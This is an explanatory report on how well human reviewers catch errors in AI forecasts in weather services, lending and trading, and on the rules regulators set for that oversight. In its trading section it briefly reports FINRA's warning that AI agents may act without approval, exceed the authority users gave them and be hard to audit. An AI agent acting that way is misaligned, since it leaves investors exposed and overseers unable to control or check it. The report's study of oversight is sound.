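General evidence on human-AI teams suggests that reviewers often make good AI output worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

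People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the person and the AI working separately. The gap was slightly larger, at 0.27, when people chose between fixed options, as they usually do when reviewing a forecast.

The average hides two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat them both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both:

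| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at recognising when the AI is wrong. If so, expert review works best where the expert is still better than the model. An organisation can test which is better by scoring forecasts that each made without the other's help.

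More recent experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers. Among the 171 results that included a score for the AI alone, people and AI together performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Those two comparisons are exploratory, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

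Neither analysis settles whether a weather service or bank should keep its reviewers. Both measure average performance, so a reviewer who makes many forecasts slightly worse but prevents one disaster could look like a failure. Few participants had a professional forecaster's knowledge or stake in the result, so field records are better evidence of how professional reviewers perform.

### What forecasters add to weather models

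Weather services have unusually long records of this kind. Huntemann (2015) compares four decades of official US National Weather Service forecasts with statistical guidance, which uses a model's past errors to correct its output.

In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues compared forecasters at a national US office with the models they used. Over two decades, the forecasters did 20–40% better than two US models at predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall in the next day. They did 5–15% better than ECMWF's model. They also improved on statistical guidance for temperature, generally by a large amount when they changed it by at least 8°F.

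But the forecasters did not beat the best guidance available at about the same time, which combined many forecasts and corrected their systematic errors. Forecasters who beat a raw model may therefore be doing by hand what software could do. Baars, Mass and Albright likewise note in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* that a simple average of statistical guidance from two or more models had done particularly well against people in forecasting contests. To judge whether its reviewers help, a weather service should compare their forecasts with the best automated forecast it could issue instead.

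The closest recent test of expert review for AI weather models comes from the US National Hurricane Center. Its forecasters look at many models and then issue an official forecast of each storm's track and wind strength. The centre tested the new AI models with its partners before starting to use them as guidance during the 2025 season, according to a National Weather Service interview with Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science and operations officer. So for at least part of that season, the experts who issued the official forecasts could see the AI's forecast and change it.

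Google DeepMind's and ECMWF's AI models both had smaller average track errors than the official hurricane forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific in 2025, according to *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) by the Miami television station Local 10. DeepMind's model was ahead again in 2026 up to 6 September, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

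DeepMind's model beat the expert forecasters on storm tracks in 2025, even though the experts did better than usual that year. CIRA's *New Publication*, a research institute's summary of the centre's own assessment, reports that the official Atlantic track forecasts were better than the 2020–2024 average at every range. DeepMind's model also beat combinations of models that had been corrected for past errors, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025).

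The ECMWF AI model that did so well on tracks showed essentially no skill in forecasting storm intensity. A forecaster who knew this could use its track and ignore its winds, but an approver who could only accept or reject the whole forecast would have to take both or neither. DeepMind's model, by contrast, led the preliminary scores for both intensity and track. The official intensity forecasts had larger errors than normal, mainly because so many storms strengthened rapidly, according to ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting AI emerges as top hurricane model in 2025* (2026).

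Experts can forecast well even when models disagree, as they did for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. NOAA reports that the models' predicted tracks varied widely. Four days before landfall, the official forecast showed a major hurricane crossing western Jamaica, with a track error of only 11 nautical miles. The official track forecasts for the storm were more accurate than those of every model except DeepMind's, which were about as good or slightly better. Following DeepMind's model throughout would therefore have worked just as well.

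These scores don't measure how often forecasters caught a bad AI forecast. To find out, researchers would have to identify the occasions when DeepMind's track was furthest off and measure how closely the official forecast followed it. Experts who are slightly less accurate than the AI on ordinary days could more than make up for it on those occasions. The official forecasts were also the most consistent from one run to the next, as ClickOrlando notes, which helps people planning an evacuation.

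Warnings for tornadoes and hail leave much less time for review. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens et al., 2018) describes four years of trials in which software identified storms and suggested the probability of a hazard, and National Weather Service forecasters chose among four levels of automation. The forecasters issued their warnings in time and could concentrate on explaining the threat and how confident they were.

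The forecasters used the software's suggested probabilities more each year as the developers improved them, which could mean either well-placed trust or less checking. The trials show that forecasters can share control with the software under pressure, but not whether the forecasters' changes made the warnings more accurate than the software's own.

### Planners, merchants and lenders

*Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examines more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Software produced each forecast, and the companies' planners could then adjust it. The researchers could compare both versions with actual sales to see which adjustments had helped and which had not.

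In three of the four companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to improve it most, while small ones often reduced it. Planners also moved the forecast in the wrong direction more often when they raised it than when they lowered it, which suggests they were too optimistic about sales. Reviewers who question increases more than decreases might therefore catch more of the planners' own errors.

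In a field experiment reported in 2020, Kesavan and Kushwaha tested the effect of letting merchants at a car-parts retailer override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by almost 6% on average, but they helped with products whose sales were still growing, for which the tool had less history to learn from.

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) ran a randomised experiment with firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit. They gave a slider for adjusting an AI-based credit model to some of these lenders, who then made better credit decisions than lenders without it. None of the three studies involved forecasts of share prices, where the expert is less likely to know something the market doesn't.

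### When an expert's change helps

Private information explains much of the difference. A planner may know about a sales promotion that isn't in the software's data, and a lender may have heard that a customer is about to lose its main contract. Cao and colleagues found that human analysts had a similar advantage over an AI analyst when covering companies in financial distress. With a mature product, a merchant and a tool work from much the same sales history, and the tool usually processes it better. An expert's advantage can also disappear when a developer adds the missing information to the model.

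The size of the change is a clue to whether the expert has such information. Large changes improved forecasts more than small ones did, both in sales planning and in US temperature forecasting. Someone who changes a temperature forecast by 10°F probably has a reason, while someone who changes it by 1°F may be reacting to a hunch and has little to gain even if the hunch is right. Telling experts to make larger changes would not give them better reasons for making them.

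Banning small changes would prevent many useless edits, but it could also make people less willing to use the forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. A better rule may be to allow small changes only where records show that they do no harm.

Feedback also differs between these jobs. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and the National Weather Service routinely compares its forecasters' scores with those of statistical guidance. A lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays. If the lender rejects the applicant, nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. Reviewers who turn down too many good loans can therefore continue for years without seeing their mistakes, unless the organisation tests some of their rejections.

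Experts may not have time to review every forecast carefully. At three minutes each, 1,000 forecasts take 50 hours to review. An expert who has to review them all in one eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each, which is enough to notice an impossible temperature but not to compare the forecast with other evidence. The forecasters whom Cains and colleagues interviewed already had more information than they could read, especially in severe weather. If an organisation adds a review step without adding staff, its experts may sign off on nearly all forecasts without properly checking them.

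### Why the check has to be independent

A second opinion is valuable only if it doesn't repeat the errors of the first. The arithmetic is simplest when an expert and a model are equally accurate, neither is consistently too high or too low, and an organisation averages their two forecasts:

error variance of the average = error variance of one forecast × (1 + correlation) / 2

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts cuts the error variance (the average squared error) by 50% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 5% if the correlation is 0.9. If each forecast has a typical error of 10, the average has a typical error of about 7.1 in the first case and 9.7 in the second.

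Averaging an expert's forecast with the model's can reduce accuracy even if the expert is independent. If the model's typical error is 10 and the expert's is 20, a simple average has a typical error of about 11.2. The expert's forecast should then get less weight, or the expert should change the model's forecast only for a specific reason.

Independence matters as much when reviewers accept or reject forecasts. In the example of 1,000 forecasts, the first reviewer missed 20 of the 50 bad ones. If an equally skilled second reviewer checks only the forecasts the first accepted, and their mistakes are independent, the second will catch 12 of those 20. If both rely on the same misleading chart, the second may catch none. In either case, the second reviewer will wrongly reject about 46 more good forecasts.

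Reviewers lose their independence in several ways. Those who see the model's answer first tend to move towards it, so some review processes ask for their estimate beforehand. Reviewers may also check one model against another that shares its data, as Germany's AICON and ICON do. Comparing AICON's wind speed with a weather station reading is a more independent check than comparing it with ICON's forecast, even though ICON is far more sophisticated.

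A second AI system won't necessarily catch a bad forecast either. In the *AutoAnalysis* project, Vaccaro and colleagues used an AI agent from a different family of models to audit the agents that had extracted the data. The auditor agreed closely with them, but the researchers caution that models from different families may make similar errors and that agreement doesn't establish accuracy. The same caution applies when a bank asks one language model to check another's share forecast, since both may have learned from the same news and commentary.

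### False assurance

Ben Green, a researcher on government and technology, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for it. He argues that people often cannot do what these policies ask, such as recognise which of an algorithm's outputs are wrong. He also argues that the promise of a human check gives agencies and the public a false sense of security, so agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected.

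Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm before adopting it and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because many organisations treat the presence of an expert as evidence that oversight works.

The Met Office takes a more favourable view of human expertise. Its 2026 article on Google's latest weather models, *Exploring future forecasting*, calls expert meteorologists "indispensable". It says they interpret subtle signals in the atmosphere and disagreements between models, and give clear advice and warnings. Elsewhere, the Met Office argues that AI models may struggle with rare or extreme events because they don't yet fully capture the underlying physics. In the Science Museum's *Rain in five minutes*, Ramsdale adds that AI models can't show how they reached their conclusions, whereas physics-based models are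 transparent.

The argument from extremes is a good reason to keep people involved, though it has weakened now that AI ensembles have done well on record heat. It also doesn't show that forecasters notice when an AI model has failed on an extreme. The Met Office's article gives no figures on how often its experts improve an AI forecast, and the hurricane results suggest that experts can't reliably improve the best ones. A forecaster can still be indispensable for the third task, because a council can't work out which roads to close just from a more accurate rainfall figure.

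The two positions are more similar than they look, because the Met Office doesn't rely on review alone. It says that it puts new AI techniques through its existing validation before using them in operational forecasts. Göcke and colleagues describe how Germany's weather service likewise tested AICON in its daily routine from September 2025, months before full operation. Such tests can reveal a consistent fault, such as underestimated winds, that a reviewer looking at one forecast at a time could easily miss. They are much closer to Green's proposal than a rule requiring someone to sign each forecast would be.

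Andrew Tupper, who heads early-warning services at the World Meteorological Organization, relies more on the individual. In Fiji Sun's *‘Don’t switch your brain off’* (2026), he urges weather services and the public to embrace AI without trusting it blindly. The advice is sound, but Skitka's students were given a similar warning and still followed most of their aid's wrong instructions. Where the law requires human review, an organisation has even more reason to measure what its reviewers catch, because it can't drop a review that fails.

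### Approving an agent's trades

When a forecasting agent also trades, the reviewer has to judge the trade as well as the forecast. A forecast that a share will probably rise can be sound even if the order based on it is too large or uses borrowed money that the investor can't afford to lose. Someone who approves the order because the forecast looks reasonable hasn't checked whether the order itself is too risky.

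Rejecting or delaying an order can also lose the investor money. If a reviewer rejects an AI agent's order to sell a falling share, the investor still owns the share. If the forecast gain on a purchase is 0.5% and the share typically rises by 0.1% while the order awaits approval, the delay takes a fifth of the expected gain from each good purchase. Delay can also make a weather warning less useful, but other forecasters don't affect when the storm arrives, whereas other traders can buy the share before the order is approved.

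Approving orders one by one can also hide the total risk. Ten orders that each put 2% of a portfolio into a different chipmaker might look modest individually, but together they commit a fifth of the portfolio to one industry. The reviewer needs to see what the investor would own after the trade, preferably from the broker's records. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute, because whatever led it to a bad trade may also have affected the summary.

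Many agents will trade too often for anyone to approve each order. A person can instead set limits in advance, which the broker's software enforces, and review only the orders that exceed them. But an alert is useless if nobody has to act on it. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. No AI forecast was involved. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, before the market opened its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

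A firm that wants an effective check therefore has to name the person who receives the alert, give them the power to halt the agent, and decide what happens to open positions after a halt. It also has to choose what the agent does if nobody answers the alert. Stopping new purchases is usually safer than carrying on, though an agent halfway through reducing a dangerous position may need to finish.

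## Do audit trails and accountability make people check?

An audit trail records a forecast, what people did with it and what happened. Like Knight Capital's emails about a fault, it is useless if nobody reads it. Investigators can use it to find out why a decision went wrong, and a firm can use it to check whether someone has tampered with a model. Managers also hope that people will check forecasts more carefully if they know they may have to explain themselves.

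Each use of an audit trail needs different evidence. Investigators need a complete record. To catch tampering, the firm needs a record that the tamperer can't edit. Only an experiment can show whether keeping records makes people more careful.

### What the record should contain

Suppose a road authority salts its roads when the chance of ice is above 20%. One night it leaves a road unsalted, ice forms and a car skids. A useful record of that night might look like this:

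| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and input data | Version 4.2, observations up to 15:00 |
| Forecast as first issued | Low of 30°F, issued at 15:40 |
| Stated confidence | 60% chance of ice |
| Who saw it | Forecaster at 15:52, road manager at 16:10 |
| Override and reason | Chance cut to 15%, "cloud by midnight" |
| Action | Road not salted |
| Outcome | Ice at 04:00, cloud at 06:00 |

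Someone who saw only the final 15% might blame the AI forecast. The full record shows that the crew would have salted if the forecaster had left the model's figure alone. To judge whether the override was reasonable, an investigator would also need the satellite pictures the forecaster had at the time. The forecaster should write down the reason straight away, because it's hard to give an honest account of why cloud seemed likely once you know that ice formed.

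The record also has to include forecasts that nobody changed, or the authority can't count the bad ones its staff accepted. Even then, the record can show that the road manager opened the forecast, but not that the manager compared it with anything. If forecasters wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model's, the authority could calculate how much weight they gave the model's estimate.

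Forecasting agents built on language models need a fuller record. The same request can produce a different answer each time, as it did with Choi and colleagues' pension portfolios, so an investigator can't rely on rerunning the model to recover an old answer. The firm has to save the answer itself, along with the agent's instructions and copies of the web pages it read, because those pages may change.

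### Scoring every step

With both the original and the final forecast on record, an organisation can work out which steps improved it. Businesses call this measure forecast value added. The starting point is a naive forecast that takes no skill, such as repeating last month's sales:

| Step | Average error | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 20 | |
| Model's forecast | 12 | 8 better |
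| After human adjustment | 14 | 2 worse |

The company would do better without the adjustments, but a manager who compares only the final forecast with the naive one will see an improvement of 6 and may conclude that the adjustments are working. Comparing the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts is fair even if people choose to adjust the hardest cases, because both are scored against the same outcome.

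The company shouldn't ban adjustments yet, because an average can hide useful ones. Suppose planners changed 40 of 100 forecasts. Raising 30 of them increased the error by an average of 10 each, and lowering the other 10 reduced it by an average of 10 each. The total error rose by 300 − 100 = 200, or an average of 2 across all 100 forecasts. The company should question the upward adjustments and keep the downward ones, as the field results on sales planners would broadly suggest.

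Weather services can do this scoring quickly because they usually know the outcome within days. Suppose a forecaster's overrides improve the forecast 55% of the time. It takes about 400 independent overrides to distinguish that record from coin tossing with reasonable confidence. A forecaster who makes two a day will reach that number in less than seven months, but a fund manager who makes two a month will need almost 17 years.

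Investment returns are an even noisier guide. Suppose a fund manager's method beats the market by 2 percentage points a year on average, but the result in any one year typically differs from that average by 10 points. After five years, there is still about a one-in-three chance that the fund is behind the market. An employer who looks only at returns could easily sack this manager and keep one who was merely lucky. Scoring each forecast separately gives the employer more evidence, though less than the same number of independent forecasts would, because share prices tend to move together.

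### The altered models at Two Sigma

All of this scoring depends on the firm using the model it approved. At Two Sigma, a large US hedge fund firm that trades on the output of computer models, staff could change the stored settings of models that were already trading clients' money, according to an order the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued in January 2025. Employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not deal with it until August 2023. In the meantime, one modeller made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make investments for its clients that it would not otherwise have made.

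The SEC found that Two Sigma had no adequate written procedures for dealing with the weakness and had failed to supervise the modeller. The firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

US authorities announced criminal and civil charges against the modeller, Jian Wu, on 11 September 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025). Prosecutors allege that he made his models appear to earn higher returns than they did, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* (2025), and the SEC dates the scheme from November 2021 to August 2023. Stempel reports for Reuters that the scheme allegedly brought Wu 23.5 million dollars in pay and cost clients 165 million, which Two Sigma has repaid. Wu was a fugitive when the authorities announced the charges, and no court had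 tested them.

Fairly simple controls could have stopped this. The firm could have let modellers propose changes to a live model but required someone else to approve and install them. It could also have used software to compute a short code (a hash) from the approved settings and stored it where modellers couldn't edit it. Changing even one setting produces a different code, so comparing the live model's code with the stored one every day would have revealed an unauthorised change within a day, whereas the scheme lasted about 21 months by the SEC's dates. The comparison only works if somebody has to respond to a mismatch, and it can't show whether the approved settings were any good.

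Two Sigma is a clearer case of over-reliance than Zillow. Its employees had known for years that someone could alter its models, so the firm had good reason to check them, but it kept trading on their output. Zillow, by contrast, may have bought homes on forecasts that seemed reasonable at the time.

### Having to explain a decision

Few studies have tested whether accountability makes people check automated advice. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. In one, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made students accountable for different parts of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Employers should therefore consider what they hold people accountable for, because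 a forecaster who has to explain only late warnings has a reason to check less.

The other experiment is *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. It is encouraging that accountability seems to have helped most where the advice was poor, but the experiment needs repeating because each group had about 13 students.

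In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding airline pilots accountable in a flight simulator did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Professional pilots already know they are responsible for a flight, so an experimenter's demand may add little. The same could be true of weather forecasters.

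Wilkins's own experiment comes closest to testing whether record-keeping matters. Forty people played a game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he wasn't collecting data. The two groups differed in how much they shared and in their scores. Because Wilkins varied both the recording and the interview, his results can't show which one people responded to. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* also reports on 40 people working with an AI agent, and found that those who expected to justify their strategy shared more and took more time. Taking more time could mean thinking harder, but neither task tested whether people would catch bad advice.

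None of these experiments shows that logging alone reduces over-reliance on forecasts, and there is no good evidence elsewhere that it does. A proper test would log everyone's decisions, tell only half the participants about the log and ask nobody for an explanation. It would also have to run for months, because people may soon forget about a log that nobody mentions and, as Wilkins points out, nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

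Logging could even increase over-reliance if people have to give reasons only when they reject a forecast. Rejecting a forecast then takes more work than accepting it and leaves a signed statement that a manager can criticise later. An organisation could reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where people accept the forecast. People may then have to defend accepting a forecast too, but researchers have yet to test this approach.

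People also adapt to whoever is judging them. Wilkins cites a review that found accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know their audience's views. Few employees are in that position, since a forecaster usually knows whether the head of the office likes the new AI model. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting and accountability, told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that accountability almost always affects people's decisions, but not always for the better. If the head of the office is enthusiastic about the model, forecasters who have to explain their decisions may follow it more closely, even when they have good reason to doubt it.

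### Judging the method or the result

An employer can hold forecasters accountable for their accuracy or for how they reached their forecasts. Researchers compared the two over ten months in 2014 and 2015, in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The experiment's 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The researchers judged some people only on accuracy, some only on their method and others equally on both. All three groups received the same training.

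Half of the method score came from other forecasters' ratings of people's written reasoning. The other half came from activity that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many news links they opened. An audit trail could easily record the same activity.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and graded the averages using a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, the group judged on both accuracy and method 0.30, and the group judged on method 0.33. The differences between individual forecasters were smaller. The advantage of being judged on accuracy was greater for later questions in the tournament, which suggests that these people learned more from their results.

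People judged on their method wrote more persuasive explanations than people judged on accuracy. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the times they saw an explanation from the first group, compared with 8.2% for the second. But when readers changed their forecasts, the first group's explanations improved accuracy no more than the second's. A firm that requires a written reason for every override can therefore expect more convincing reasons, but not necessarily better overrides.

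A group that nobody held accountable did worse still, at 0.41, though this is weaker evidence because the researchers recruited that group separately. The tournament didn't involve AI advice, so it shows how accountability affects accuracy but not whether it makes people question a model.

Judging people on accuracy makes most sense when they get frequent, clear feedback. The tournament's forecasters received about three results a month, and weather forecasters get more. In finance, where luck can hide skill for years, judging people on both accuracy and process seems better. Doing so reduced accuracy only slightly in the tournament, and it partly protects an analyst who checked everything but was unlucky.

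Blaming people for individual results can also push them from one error to its opposite. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, write that critics blame intelligence agencies both for missing threats and for false alarms, even when nobody could have predicted the event. They call this "accountability ping-pong" and recommend agreeing on measures of accuracy instead. A weather service has the same problem if its forecasters issue too many warnings after a missed flood, then too few after complaints about false alarms. Scoring them on a whole season's probabilities would give them less reason to overreact to the latest complaint.

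### Planting errors on purpose

An organisation can test whether people check by planting forecasts it knows are wrong, as Skitka did in her flight task. A bank could slip a few into an analyst's queue and withdraw any the analyst approves before anyone trades on them. It would learn the result the same day, without waiting to see how the market moved.

The planted error must be one the analyst can find, such as the use of last year's profit or another company's sales. The bank should also count how many sound forecasts the analyst rejects, because otherwise someone who rejects everything will get a perfect score. The bank also needs to plant a fair number of errors. If an analyst catches 12 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%.

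*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test of this kind, but the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the test does not directly measure how carefully people check. The model checked financial briefs that contained either no error or one planted wrong figure, such as one with transposed digits. It was told to count each lookup of a line in a company's accounts as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours. Looking up all nine lines therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs (27/600) contained an error. The model caught about a third of the planted errors with one lookup and all of them with nine.

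Planted errors can distort the behaviour they are meant to measure. By the same arithmetic, if only 1% of a bank's real briefs contain an error, a full check takes 27 minutes and saves an average of 6. If the bank plants errors in another 5%, analysts who want to pass the test have a reason to check everything, even though this wastes time on the real briefs. They may also check less once the planting stops, so their score could overstate how carefully they normally work.

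*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes repeating such tests over time, which would show whether people get worse at checking as they do less of the work themselves. Snellman had the same worry about weather forecasters in 1977. The paper also cautions that planted errors measure only how well people catch the kinds of error that were planted. For example, forecasters who catch nearly all the wrong wind speeds planted in a test may still miss made-up town names on a map.

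## What do regulators and weather services require?

Most of the main rules on AI in finance and weather call for things that ought to make errors easier to catch, such as a log, a test before use, or a person with the power to overrule the system. None requires an organisation to measure how many bad forecasts its staff catch, for example by planting errors. Some of the rules are binding, and a firm that breaks them can face a penalty, while others are only guidance on good practice.

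| Rule | Status | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest | Keep logs and let a person overrule the system |
| EU algorithmic-trading rules | Law | Limit orders, monitor trading live and be able to cancel orders at once |
| UK Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime | Binding rules | Avoid foreseeable harm to customers and make senior managers answerable |
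| US model-risk guidance for banks | Guidance | Test models and have independent experts challenge them |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Guidance, proposed in November 2025 | List AI uses and control the riskier ones more strictly |
| World Meteorological Organization statements | Guidance | Verify AI models before use and keep experts responsible |

### Forecasts inside and outside the EU AI Act

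The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and an annex lists many of these by purpose. The financial uses on the list are judging individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risks and setting prices for their life and health insurance. A model that forecasts whether a person will repay a loan is therefore high-risk, but the list does not include models that forecast whether a company will repay, forecast share prices or suggest a portfolio.

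Weather forecasting isn't on the list either. The list does include AI that acts as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that closed icy roads automatically might count, but an ice forecast that a road manager reads before deciding whether to close them probably doesn't. The oversight duties will therefore cover AI used to assess car loan applications but generally not AI used to forecast floods, even though a missed flood can kill people.

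Lenders don't have to meet these duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

### The power to overrule

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The developer must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

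Overseers need the power to reject an output, because spotting an error is useless if nobody can act on it. Awareness of automation bias is a much weaker safeguard. Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they had been warned that it could err. Article 14 also sets no standard for how many errors overseers should catch or how many good forecasts they may spoil. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people stop worrying about an AI system once a person is overseeing it.

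For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the Act sets a stricter rule that does not apply to lenders. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Verifying it separately helps keep the second check independent of the first.

In the UK, the FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change financial services for consumers by 2030. His report, *The Mills Review* (2026), describes five roles for the person, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who only monitors what it does. The fourth is the approver, who authorises actions that the AI has prepared. *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the review doesn't treat a "human in the loop" as a safeguard in itself. Reviewers need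 the right information and a real ability to question the output, and firms should require more human control where an action is costly or hard to reverse.

That is closer to the experimental evidence than Article 14 is, but the review only makes recommendations. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice that take a similar approach. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA wants firms to keep oversight meaningful rather than treat it as box-ticking, but it proposed no new rules.

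Singapore's proposed guidelines also match controls to risk. The country's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, would have firms rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. A firm could then apply stricter controls to a model whose forecasts trigger trades than to one whose forecasts analysts read as background. But a firm could underrate its reliance on a model if it doesn't know how its staff use it. For example, a model that officially only supports analysts may in practice determine their decisions if they accept everything it produces.

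### Logs and near-misses

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help developers and users identify risks and monitor the systems. Organisations that use such a system must generally keep its logs for at least six months. If a borrower defaults after 18 months, a log kept for only six would already have been deleted when the forecast proved wrong. Banks must keep these logs with the other records that financial law requires, which may mean keeping them for longer.

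A lender might also comply with Article 12 without logging why a loan officer overrode a credit forecast, which an investigator would need to know. The article requires logs for remote biometric identification to identify the people who verified each match, but it sets no similar requirement for credit forecasts. Mills wants firms to be able to reconstruct the basis for an AI's answer, which would require a fuller record. Even a fuller record would mainly help people investigate errors afterwards, since there is no good evidence that logging alone makes staff check more carefully.

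The FCA has also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). It plans to use these reports to learn from errors that cause no harm. If trading agents exceeded their limits harmlessly 50 times for every serious loss, the regulator could have 51 cases to study instead of one. In practice it would get fewer, because firms won't notice every near-miss and may prefer not to report some that they do.

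### Testing and challenging a bank's models

For 15 years, US banks managed the risks of their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

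The guidance describes several good safeguards against over-reliance:

- Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes them start earlier, they tell users about its limitations and consider limiting its use.
- They compare its forecasts with what happened, and keep doing so as markets and customers change.
- They subject it to "effective challenge" by experts who know enough to criticise it, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get it changed.

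More training can't replace the influence that the guidance demands. A junior analyst may know exactly what is wrong with a credit model but be unable to stop a profitable lending business from using it. The guidance also recommends measuring results where a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement. This is close to scoring human adjustments separately, although it concerns judgement in building the model more than a loan officer's later overrides.

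The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing, but banks still have to decide on suitable controls for them. The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical forecast of loan defaults but not a language model's written forecast for the same borrowers. This gap is awkward because one of the tests in the guidance is to try a model on a later period than the one it learned from. A bank needs that test to find out whether a language model is forecasting or repeating outcomes from its training data. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about generative AI and agents.

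### Limits on automated trading

EU law already regulates investment firms that trade by algorithm, whether or not the algorithm uses AI. Under the MiFID II markets directive and its technical standards, these firms must test their algorithms, limit the price, value and volume of orders, and be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of a problem.

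These rules directly address the failure at Knight Capital, where the systems sent warnings that nobody had a duty to read. They also give supervisors specific requirements to check. But cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, and an order within every limit can still rest on a bad forecast. A limit of 1 million euros on an agent's purchases of a share, for example, caps the loss from a wrong forecast but doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

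FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, takes a looser approach to AI agents. In its 2026 oversight report, it warned that agents might act without a person's approval, exceed the authority users meant to give them and be hard to audit. It suggested that firms consider tracking agents' actions, restricting what they can do and deciding where a person should step in. The report created no new duties, but brokers' existing duties to supervise their business and keep records still apply.

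### When a chatbot gives advice

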